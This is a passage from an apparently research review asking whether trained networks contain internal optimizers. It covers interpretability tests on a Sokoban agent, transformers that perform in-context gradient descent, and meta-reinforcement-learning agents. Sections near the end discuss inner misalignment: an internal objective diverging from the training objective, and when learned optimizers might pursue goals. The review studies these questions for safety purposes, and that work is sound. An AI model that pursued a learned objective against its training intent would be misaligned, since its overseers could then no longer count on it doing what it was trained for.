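All these interventions show effects only on the inputs that researchers try. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation in terms of weights can describe the procedure itself. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found weights through which activity for one direction suppresses activity for another on the same square. They inferred that these weights carry out a selection step and predicted that, without it, two equally good routes would both stay active. They confirmed this by setting the weights to zero on a level with two such routes.

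This is the strongest and most laborious test. It also depends on human judgement, because someone must decide what each component represents. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. An explanation may fit everything researchers have labelled and still omit an important step.

### Why evaluation is the hardest requirement

A researcher can train a probe for plans by using the agent's later moves as labels, but those moves don't provide labels for the plans it rejected. The researcher also doesn't know what formula the network would use to score a plan, or whether a high score would appear as a high activation.

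Search requires a separate score for each candidate plan, so finding information about "value" in general isn't enough to identify it. The Sokoban network was also trained to estimate its future reward, and should therefore contain information about how well the game is going whether or not it compares plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for separate scores for each plan and found none.

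Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates routes is qualitative. In some levels, their probes show a short route forming and then being replaced by a longer one that works. The agent may have predicted that the short route would fail, but a rule that weakens any path touching an obstacle while other paths keep growing could produce the same probe results.

A more convincing experiment would find two candidate routes in the activations at once, along with the activity that ranks them. Reversing the ranking without altering either route should make the network switch routes. The ranking should also depend on consequences, so blocking the far end of one route should lower its score before the agent moves. If patching the old score back in then restored the original choice, the result would be hard to explain unless the network was comparing the routes.

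### Checking the methods on known algorithms

Like model organisms, networks with a known algorithm let researchers check their interpretability methods, because a method that reports a different algorithm is wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. In one example, the compiled network sorts numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each one, which gives its place in the sorted list. An attention layer then moves each number to its place.

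Writing such programs takes time. In *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), GPT-4-turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, and people had to write the rest. The finished collection has 121 programs. A bigger problem is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones, since most of the weights in a compiled network are zero. A method could therefore succeed on compiled networks and fail on trained ones.

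In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they patched matching parts of the program and the network, and penalized the network when the outputs differed. They also patched parts of the network that had no role in the program and penalized any effect on the output, because otherwise the network could compute part of the answer there. They then tested five automatic methods for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. The one based on activation patching did well, while a popular fast approximation to patching did poorly until it was refined.

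These benchmarks test whether a method can find the right components in small networks that do simple tasks such as counting and sorting. For telling search apart from rules of thumb, the most useful addition would be a trained network with a search procedure planted in it. If a value probe missed the planted scores, its failure to find scores in a Sokoban network would be little evidence that they are absent.

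The methods can also show that what looks like an algorithm is not one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to locate the components involved, which accounted for 96% of the model's performance in Llama3-8B. Probes could read the answer only at the last position and from the middle layers onwards. About 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough to produce correct answers.

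Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each neuron was active and used the logit lens to see which answers it promoted. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular range of inputs, or to even numbers. The model produces the correct answer because many such heuristics each raise its probability a little. They matched 91% of the important neurons to heuristics like these. Disabling the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on problems where that heuristic applied than on others.

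This is good evidence that the models don't use the column-by-column method taught in schools, but it has limits. People chose the categories of heuristic, and a neuron needed only about 60% overlap with a category to qualify. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes working digit by digit difficult. Column subtraction isn't a search either, so the result doesn't show how often heuristics replace search. However, a collection of heuristics can pass both probing and patching tests, and researchers had to examine individual neurons to recognize this one.

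### How much evidence is enough?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence normally narrows the possible explanations to a class instead of identifying one. He and colleagues put a price on narrowing them further. For a given claim, they measure how much information each intervention provides, on average, against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If that amount is D and the acceptable error rate is ε, certifying the claim takes at least

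log(1/ε)/D

interventions on average. With a 5% error rate and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no amount of data will do, as with the two networks that behave identically.

The main examples from He and colleagues are claims that a few attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, carry the answer to a task at least 90% of the time. The number of interventions needed to test such a claim depends on how close the heads' success rate is to 90%, and halving the gap quadruples it. For claims that were false by half a percentage point, estimating the success rate from 100 prompts, as researchers often do, led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time. With enough interventions, they certified 220 of 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion weights.

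They also found that networks that perform similarly can differ internally. Ten training runs of one small language model, identical except for their random starting points, all reached at least 91% accuracy on a task about names. In two of the runs, a single head carried the answer, while other runs needed two, three or possibly five heads. Evidence about the mechanism in one trained network therefore may not apply to another, even one with the same design and training data. These certificates also establish only which heads matter, not what algorithm they carry out.

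Negative claims take much more work to establish than positive ones. A researcher needs only one example to show that some small set of heads is enough, but has to rule out every smaller set to show that none would do. That took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. Similarly, one well-tested comparison between plans would show that a network searches, but showing that it does not would require ruling out every form in which it might store and compare the plans' scores, and nobody has a list of those forms.

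## Can training on prediction produce gradient descent inside a network?

An internal optimizer is easier to recognize when researchers know in advance what objective it would use. The usual objective for fitting a linear rule to data is squared error, and the algorithms that minimize it are well understood. The most closely studied example of learned optimization is therefore a transformer that fits a linear rule to the numbers in its input. It does this by in-context learning, improving at a task from examples in the input while its weights stay fixed.

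### From regression to prediction

In 2022 Garg and colleagues set up the standard experiment by training transformers on prompts made of input-output pairs followed by an input with no answer. Each prompt used a different linear rule. The trained networks predicted about as well as least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) reports that Akyürek and colleagues then proved that a transformer with suitable weights can run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that von Oswald and co-workers found a simpler construction in which one attention layer performs one gradient step.

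This training nearly forces a network to acquire a learning algorithm, because the rule changes with every prompt. Language models, however, learn in context even though nobody trains them to. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore switched to next-token prediction, the objective used for language models.

Each of their sequences starts from a random vector, typically of ten numbers. Each later vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus a little noise. W is a random rotation or reflection that changes from sequence to sequence, and the network has to predict each vector from those before it. In harder versions, the network sees only part of each vector, or the rule that produces the next vector is nonlinear.

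When the network is trained on prediction instead, every sequence still has its own hidden rule, and estimating that rule is still the best strategy. But the data no longer comes divided into inputs and targets, so the network has to learn that each element is the target for the one before it.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the network predicts the next element by multiplying the current one by a matrix Φ. The squared error of this rule on the sequence so far is

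L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φs(t)‖²

where the sum runs over every pair of neighbouring elements already seen. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes Φ to

Φ + η Σ (s(t+1) − Φs(t)) s(t)ᵀ

so each pair contributes its current error multiplied by its input.

The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). With Φ = 0, the errors are 2 and 4, and the sum of each error times its input is 2×1 + 4×2 = 10. A step size of 0.1 moves Φ to 1, so the predicted value after 4 is 4. The errors are now 1 and 2, the sum is 5, and a second step moves Φ to 1.5. The true next value is 8, and each further step halves the prediction's remaining distance from it.

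| Gradient steps | Φ | L(Φ) | Predicted next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | 7 |

An attention layer can arrive at the same predictions without storing Φ anywhere. For every token it computes a key and a value, and for the current token a query. Linear attention multiplies each key by the query and uses the result to weight the corresponding value:

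output = Σ v(i) (k(i) · q)

Most language models use softmax attention instead, which exponentiates these products and rescales them to add up to one.

Now suppose that each token contains its own element and the one before it. The layer's weights can set each token's key to the earlier element and its value to its own element times η, and set the query to the current element. In the example, the token for 2 then has key 1 and value 0.2, the token for 4 has key 2 and value 0.4, and the query is 4. The output is 0.2×(1×4) + 0.4×(2×4) = 0.8 + 3.2 = 4, the same as after one gradient step.

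The match is exact because, when Φ starts at 0, each pair's error equals its target. If Φ starts anywhere else, the value has to be η times the error, and the layer adds its output to the prediction already stored in the token. With the errors 1 and 2 from the second step, the output is 0.1×(1×4) + 0.2×(2×4) = 2, which raises the prediction from 4 to 6. von Oswald and colleagues proved the same result for vectors of any length. The layer performs the step at every position in the sequence at once.

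### What several layers can do

Simply stacking such layers doesn't give several proper gradient steps, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. After one layer, the token for 4 has used both pairs and in effect has Φ = 1, while the token for 2 has used only the pair (1, 2) and has Φ = 0.2. A second layer would combine errors computed with these different values of Φ, which would make the procedure biased and probably slower than real gradient descent.

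The group found a way around this. In the example, the least-squares value of Φ is 10/5, where 10 is the sum of targets times inputs and 5 is the sum of squared inputs. The best prediction is therefore 10 × (4/5) = 8. A network can use most of its layers to work out x = 4/5, and then one more to multiply by 10. Linear attention can't divide, but it can approach the quotient by multiplying and adding:

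x ← x + α(4 − 5x)

Starting from 0 with α = 0.1, x becomes 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, and approaches 0.8. The earlier tokens supply only the raw elements from which the layer computes the 5. These elements are the same in every layer, so it no longer matters that the earlier tokens have access to less of the sequence.

With α = 0.2 the example needs only one step, so a well-chosen step size reduces the number of layers needed. Each layer in the full construction can have its own step size, along with a momentum term that uses the previous two estimates. For vectors, dividing by 5 becomes multiplying by the matrix (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where S contains the inputs so far and λ controls how strongly the method keeps Φ small. This multiplication, called preconditioning, compensates for data that vary much more in some directions than in others. Without it, such data would force gradient descent to take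 many small steps.

### What the trained networks contain

These constructions only prove that suitable weights exist. The most direct evidence that training finds them comes from networks with a single layer of linear attention, whose input tokens already contained two neighbouring elements. After training, their weights had almost exactly the predicted pattern, and their loss converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point.

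Networks with six linear layers were harder to interpret. Their weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head, but the group couldn't match the resulting formula exactly to the preconditioned method. The claim about deeper networks therefore depends mostly on probes and on how the prediction error changes.

The complete transformers had seven layers of softmax attention and received one element per token, so they first had to pair neighbouring elements, which the group calls token binding. Probes could read the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but not earlier elements. In the harder version, the network saw only 5 numbers of a 15-number state, and in theory it needs at least three consecutive observations to work out the rest. Probes in that version could recover the previous four elements.

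In later layers, one probe tested for the next element and another for the preconditioned input, which corresponds to x in the example. Both became more accurate with depth and sequence length. The second probe is more informative because any good predictor gets closer to the next element, but few other methods would need the preconditioned input. The evidence would be stronger if editing the preconditioned input changed the prediction as the theory requires.

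Over a sequence, a three-layer transformer's error fell in almost the same way as the error of three steps of the preconditioned method, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven steps. The group had tuned the method to predict well, not to imitate the networks. The three-layer result is better evidence about the mechanism, because any two near-perfect predictors have similar errors, but the three-layer network and the three-step method fell short of perfect prediction by the same amount.

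The main rival explanation is the induction head, a circuit known from language models that finds earlier elements similar to the current one and copies what followed them. After 1, 2, 4, it would match the 4 most closely with the 2 and predict 4. It needs the sharp focus of softmax attention to single out one match. The group replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its output. When the vectors were long enough, the replacement made little difference except in the first layer, where binding takes place. This counts against the induction head as the explanation for the later layers.

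Perhaps the best evidence is that the trained networks make a mistake the theory predicts. The group gave them ordinary regression prompts (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), in which x₂ is unrelated to y₁. A network that pairs every item with the next will treat x₂ as the answer to y₁, so nearly half of its examples will be wrong. The networks did learn from these prompts, but less well than they could have, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares fitted to the same mixture of true and false pairs shows the same rise. Performance improved considerably when the group placed a trained separator token between the pairs.

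### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

If ordinary transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, one layer that solves the problem exactly should be able to replace several of those layers. The group built such a layer, the mesa-layer, which was the forerunner of the regression solver in MesaNet. At each position it updates its previous solution instead of starting again. On the linear sequences, one mesa-layer predicted better than six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network, with softmax attention for the binding followed by a mesa-layer, beat the seven-layer transformer.

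This is what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary transformers do. Least squares is the best method for these data, so an exact solver would beat any approximate algorithm, whether or not that algorithm was gradient descent. Small language models with mesa-layers matched pure softmax models at two layers and came close at four. The group acknowledges that this doesn't show that standard language models optimize internally.

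The original mesa-layer was slow to train because it processed each sequence one token at a time. The 2023 paper sketched a parallel version that approximates the solution in repeated rounds, as MesaNet's solver does. von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with a transformer and with DeltaNet, whose layers take one gradient step per token instead of solving the whole problem. On four language tests, MesaNet averaged 40.6, DeltaNet 40.2 and the transformer 42.2. A control model whose attention layers each reached back only four tokens averaged 25.5, so these tests depend on longer context. On eight other tests, the control came within two points of MesaNet, so those tests provide little evidence about in-context learning. On the first four, solving the whole problem scored less than half a point higher than taking a single gradient step per token. The transformer outscored both, so least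 squares seems to be only part of what attention does with text.

### Other algorithms with the same answers

For a straight line there is a formula that needs no gradient steps. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs, the least-squares prediction at a new input u is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

The obstacle for a transformer is dividing by V. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) showed that layer normalization, a routine step in transformers that divides a token's activations by their standard deviation, can do this. If two of the four activations are V and −V and the other two are tiny, the standard deviation is proportional to V, so normalizing divides the tiny activations by V.

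Hagiwara trained ten two-layer networks on prompts of 50 noisy points, with the least-squares prediction as the target. In two of them, the normalization tracked the variance closely, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. The more accurate of the two had an average squared error of 0.000058. Four ordinary gradient steps with a well-chosen step size reach 0.000061, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which method a network uses. Accuracy also didn't depend on this mechanism, because a network with a correlation of only 0.46 predicted slightly better than the one with 0.99.

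Hagiwara analysed only one network in depth, and trained it under conditions that favoured the formula. The target was the exact solution, and two layers left little room for repeated steps. Hagiwara suggests that gradient descent may work better in larger networks. Still, the result complicates what counts as an optimizer. The formula finds the minimum of the squared error without trying any candidates, much as Demski's missile calculates its course. Under the 2019 definition, a network that uses the formula doesn't search, even if it gives the same answers as one that does.

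Softmax attention creates a different ambiguity. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer transformers to classify points using labelled examples in the prompt. They proved that softmax attention can carry out one step of a more flexible kind of gradient descent, in which nearby examples count for more and the step shrinks when many examples lie close to the new point. Their trained networks gave answers similar to those from such a step. But a single step from zero is also a sum of the examples' labels, weighted by their similarity to the new point. Von Oswald and colleagues treat nearly the same calculation as the alternative to their theory, because it is what an induction head does. One step can't distinguish the two descriptions, because gradient descent starts correcting its own errors only at the second step.

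Zhang and Cao show how softmax attention could make these corrections over many layers. Their task is logistic regression, which looks for a boundary between two classes. Let θ be the current boundary and z an example multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that z·θ is large when the boundary classifies the example well. With the loss Σ e^(−z·θ), dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives an average of the examples, weighted in proportion to e^(−z·θ). Softmax attention computes this kind of average. If one example has z·θ = 0 and another has z·θ = 2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the step depends mainly on the example that the boundary classifies worse.

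Each layer then performs one step of normalized gradient descent, and with more layers the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Zhang and Cao also proved that training can find such a layer, but they trained it with a gradient step as the correct answer and then applied the trained layer repeatedly. Their proof makes it more plausible that softmax transformers can perform gradient descent, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary prediction would produce this behavior.

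### When networks memorize instead

In a control experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used the same W for every sequence. A single layer did far better than one gradient step, and the researchers found almost no sign of an internal optimizer in the weights or with probes. The network had apparently stored W, so it did not need to learn W from the context.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different rules in a transformer's regression training data. With few rules, the transformer's predictions matched an estimator that knows every training rule and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The transformer did very well on those rules and poorly on new ones. Its behavior changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Above that range,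 more training data per rule moved the network towards ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights and works on new rules too.

The memorizing estimator isn't obviously less of an optimizer than the general one. If a network actually scored thousands of stored rules against the examples, it would compare more candidates than seven steps of gradient descent do. A network that generalizes well therefore doesn't necessarily search more than one that memorizes, although a match between a network's outputs and the memorizing estimator's can't show that the network works this way.

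A network that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so, as the counting networks of Gibson and colleagues did. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a classification task whose prompts always contained a relevant labelled example. In-context learning appeared and then faded as the networks memorized the labels, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak, so the ability could easily have seemed permanent.

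*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) offers an explanation. A solution that fits the training data better may be more complex and slower to learn, so it only gradually replaces one that works on new data. The takeover isn't always complete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the network ended up combining the labels in its prompt with stored knowledge of which label belonged to which example. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), in-context learning weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

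The variety of training tasks also affects whether a network keeps the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on a moderate number of tasks learned it and later lost it, while those trained on many often kept it. This suggests that the optimizer von Oswald and colleagues found should last, because every sequence uses a new W and there is no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Using the context helps a language model predict much of a text, but the start of a document offers no useful context, so the model also needs stored knowledge.

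### Pretrained language models

In a workshop version of the 2023 study, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that transformers perform well because their design favours internal optimization, and that this might underlie in-context learning in large language models. In the full paper, they limit their explanation to the settings they studied.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They put eight labelled news articles in its prompt in different orders and measured how much its predictions changed. They also trained the model on the same eight examples, using three versions of gradient descent. The order mattered much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them, and its effect on the trained models shrank as training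 went on.

This is good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMa-7B isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the model on the prompt, but weaker evidence against some other kind of internal optimizer. The algorithm learned by the small transformers fits a temporary model Φ without changing the network's weights, and it too can depend on order, because it binds each element to its neighbour. To test for such an algorithm in a language model, researchers would have to specify the temporary model and the error it minimizes, and nobody has identified which elements of a news article correspond to s(t).

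### How far is this from pursuing a goal?

The optimizer in these transformers has an internal objective, the squared error on the pairs it has seen, which differs from the training objective, the error on elements still to come. The two agree during training because a rule that fits the past of these sequences also predicts their future. They diverged on the regression prompts, where the networks kept fitting every neighbouring pair, including the false ones, although that made their answers worse. This is a small and harmless case of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

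But this optimizer chooses among values of Φ, not actions. It starts over with each sequence and keeps nothing afterwards. Its predictions don't affect the next element during training, so training did not favor taking their effects into account. In Demski's terms, it performs selection without control. A better optimizer of the same kind would predict more accurately but still have no preference about how the sequence continues. Such a preference would require training in which the network's outputs change what happens next and some outcomes score better than others, as in reinforcement learning.

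## Can reward across many tasks produce an internal learning algorithm?

Meta-reinforcement learning rewards a network for its results on a long series of related tasks, and the network has to work out each new task as it goes. In 2016 two groups showed that such a network keeps improving at a new task after its weights stop changing.

### How the training works

The simplest task is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays 1 with its own hidden probability and otherwise pays nothing. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network on it as follows:

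1. The program draws both probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and clears the network's hidden state.
2. The network chooses an arm, which pays or doesn't.
3. The network receives its last choice, the reward and the trial number as its next input, and chooses again.
4. After 100 choices the episode ends. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase total reward, and the next episode brings a new bandit.

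A network that always pulled the left arm would win 50 times per episode on average, and one that knew the better arm from the start would win about 67 times. The weights can't store which arm is better, because they are the same for every bandit and the better arm changes. To win more than 50 times on average, the network has to use its hidden state to keep track of each arm's wins and losses. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, therefore describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation.

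The network also has to learn when to explore. Suppose it has good evidence that the left arm pays 55% of the time and has never tried the right one, which pays 50% of the time on average. With one choice remaining, it should pull left. With ten remaining, pulling left every time earns 5.5 on average. Trying the right arm once, and staying with it only if it pays, earns

0.5 + 9 × (½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55) ≈ 5.98

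because an arm that pays on its first try has an average probability of two thirds.

### What the first agents learned

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 bandit problems, froze its weights and tested it on new ones. It beat two standard algorithms, UCB (which favours arms it has tried less often) and Thompson sampling (which draws a plausible payout for each arm and picks the highest). It did worse than the Gittins index, an optimal method for such problems. The results were averages over the best five of 100 training settings.

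In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used more arms and varied the number of pulls. The table gives the average total reward in three of their nine settings.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest setting, RL² performed much worse than the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, a clear case of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described.

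The method also worked in mazes that the network received only as images. Duan and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 small layouts and gave it two attempts at each. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. In larger mazes, the average fell from 180 to 152. These figures come from the best training run, and even that network sometimes forgot where the target was and started exploring again.

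The learned strategies depended heavily on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues built an 11-armed bandit in which nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which arm gave 5. Given five pulls, the network learned to pull the revealing arm first and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one would average 11. In another experiment, networks trained on pairs of arms whose probabilities added up to one did well on such pairs but worse than usual on independent arms.

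### Habit or planning?

A model-free method learns how good each action tends to be in each situation, while a model-based method learns where actions lead and uses this to plan ahead. Both 2016 groups trained their networks with model-free algorithms, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained this way could still learn to behave like a planner. They used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish habit from planning.

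Each trial begins with a choice between two actions. Action A leads to room 1 with probability 0.75 and to room 2 otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room varies between episodes. Suppose the network chooses B, ends up in room 1, which is the less likely outcome, and gets a reward. Out of habit, it would repeat B because B was just rewarded, but if it planned ahead, it would choose A, which usually leads to room 1. After that one reward, room 1 is the better room with probability 0.9, so A will lead to a reward with probability 0.66 and B with 0.34.

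The trained network chose as a planner would. But Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free method can make the same choices if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network did this. The odds of reaching each room never changed, so training could have stored a rule such as "if room 1 is giving rewards, choose A" in the weights. The network would then only need to remember which room had been giving rewards. The two-step task shows that the network's behaviour was more flexible than simple habit, but can't establish whether it looked ahead.

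### How close the agents come to the best possible strategy

A Bayes-optimal agent starts out knowing how likely every possible task is, updates these probabilities with each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. For the two-armed bandit, it only has to remember the wins and losses on each arm. After s wins and f losses, the chance that an arm pays next time is

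(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

if all payout probabilities were equally likely at the start.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal, and all ten training runs on each task converged to optimal behaviour.

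The group then compared the agents' internal states. They trained a translator to turn a network's hidden state into the optimal agent's counts. When the optimal agent acted on these translated counts, it did almost as well as with its own. Translating the counts into a hidden state and writing it into the network worked less reliably. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks store unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in different states.

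The translation is weaker evidence than the behaviour. The translator had three hidden layers, so it could do some of the calculation itself. In the bandit tasks, it matched states well even for untrained networks. An untrained recurrent network sends nearly every history to a different state, so a powerful enough translator can recover the counts from that state. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, a 2025 follow-up, added modules trained on prediction to make the record of the agent's beliefs easier to interpret.

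Optimal behaviour also doesn't require search. In principle, the value of pulling an arm depends on every sequence of wins and losses that could follow, and an agent could calculate it by looking ahead through those sequences. But the Gittins index gives each arm a score that depends only on that arm's own record, and a programmer can compute these scores in advance. A network that behaves optimally might be looking ahead, or it might have learned something like a table of scores during training.

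### Inside a transformer that learns mazes

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out which kind of algorithm it has learned. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) does this for a three-layer transformer that finds rewards in unfamiliar mazes. Fang and Rajan trained it on the correct action for each position instead of on reward, so their results show what in-context reinforcement learning can look like inside a network, but not what training on reward would produce.

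One set of tasks used a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden reward. A random list of ten numbers stood for each square, and the lists changed with every task, so the network couldn't recognize a square from training. The other set used branching mazes with up to 127 positions and a reward at the end of one branch. The network received a record of a mostly random walk. Each step was one token containing the position, the action, the next position and any reward. The network then had to choose the best action from a given position.

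Fang and Rajan compared the transformer with Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the future reward of each action in each position. Q-learning trained on the same walk until its estimates stopped changing. In the grid, the transformer did almost as well as possible once the walk had included a single reward, while Q-learning did much worse. The transformer had a large advantage because it had experience of similar mazes, and Q-learning starts every maze with none.

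Part of that advantage came from using the fact that moves are reversible. In the branching mazes, tabular Q-learning matched the transformer from positions that the walk had visited before it reached the reward. It did worse from positions visited only afterwards, because no recorded path led from them to the reward, whereas the transformer could infer the way back. In more than 60% of grid tests, the transformer also found shortcuts through squares it had never visited, compared with 2% by chance.

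A model-free algorithm should track how much reward to expect from each position. Probes could read such a value in the grid, but they predicted a value based on straight-line distance better than one based on the number of moves. This suggests the network had learned the layout and the probes were picking up distance. In the branching mazes, probes could read the value only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide a longer route.

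A model-based planner should look up the positions between its current location and the goal. Fang and Rajan blocked the final token, where the network makes its decision, from attending to any memory of a given position along the route. Blocking memories of positions in the middle of the route did not affect the choice. They concluded that the network used neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning, and proposed a different mechanism for each type of maze.

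In the grid, the network seems to arrange its memories into a map, calculate the direction of the goal and move that way without comparing routes, like Demski's missile. By the second layer, probes could locate the current position to within one square and read the angle to the goal. Blocking attention to memories near the current position or the goal reduced performance only when it was done in that layer.

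In a full branching maze, the best move is down a left or right branch at only 6 of the 127 positions, those on the path from the entrance to the reward. From anywhere else, the agent should go back up. The network goes up by default and appears to mark memories that lie on the path. Probes can read these marks near the two ends of the path in earlier layers, and also in the middle in later layers. The last layer needs only the memories of the current position to choose a move. Restricting it to unmarked memories of that position made its choices worse.

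The conclusion about planning applies to the moment of decision. By then, the memory tokens have exchanged information and connected the reward to the entrance, which could reasonably count as planning in advance. It still wouldn't be search in the 2019 sense, because a branching maze has only one direct route to the reward, with no alternative to compare.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, examined agents that did learn from reward, using RL²-style training on mazes and video games. Once an agent had solved a new task, its hidden state went around the same closed loop in every episode. They measured the stability of these loops by making a tiny change and tracking its size δ:

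λ = average of log(δ_{t+1}/δ_t)

If the change shrinks by 10% per step, λ is about −0.105. Trained agents had negative values, so they returned to the loop, while untrained networks had positive ones. The repeated episodes help drive the loop. This result is therefore better evidence of how the agents stick to a solution than of how they find one, since an agent that had compared several routes could settle into the same kind of loop.

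### Which parts of the recipe matter

When Wang and colleagues stopped showing the network its rewards, its performance fell to chance on all their bandits and on the two-step task. Memory also matters. In a maze whose goal moved between episodes, a recurrent network took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory didn't improve. Recurrence isn't always necessary. Mikulik and colleagues gave a non-recurrent network a record of the whole episode, which recovered almost all the performance on some of their tasks, though performance levelled off on others. The design of the memory may also affect how well agents handle new kinds of task. On the Meta-World benchmark, the agent in *METTA* (2026), which has an adaptive memory, generalized to unseen families of tasks substantially better than RL².

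Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied several factors separately in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights to play three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must avoid holes. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Training condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks last 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
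| Tasks last 1 episode on average | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| No credit for reward in later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

Agents need tasks that last long enough for information to become useful, and enough memory to hold it. A bandit needs less memory because each episode is short, but the score still fell to −0.052 with 32 tokens of memory. Giving actions credit for later rewards mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts had expected. In the bandit, agents trained without this credit chose almost at random at first and became more consistent with experience, which resembles Thompson sampling.

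None of these experiments removed variety by training on a single task. The best evidence that variety matters comes from prediction experiments, in which von Oswald and colleagues found almost no sign of gradient descent inside a network trained on one fixed rule. Likewise, a network trained on a bandit task could store the better arm in its weights if that arm never changed. The amount of variety needed probably depends on the network's capacity. In prediction experiments by Gibson and colleagues, networks stopped reverting to memorization above an upper threshold of task variety. They attribute this threshold to a limit on how many tasks the network can store.

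The agents were bound to fail without rewards or memory, because no algorithm could then tell which arm is better. These tests confirm that the agents use feedback to adapt, but they don't show which method of adapting the agents use.

### Do these agents count as internal optimizers?

Alignment researchers argued about this in 2020. Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist and one of Wang's co-authors, had described the results as a learning algorithm emerging spontaneously when reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on a series of related tasks. In this account, the brain's prefrontal cortex may work similarly. Some readers took the results as evidence that internal optimizers would be common. Hubinger and colleagues had already written in their 2019 paper that the two 2016 studies were the closest existing research had come to producing an internal optimizer.

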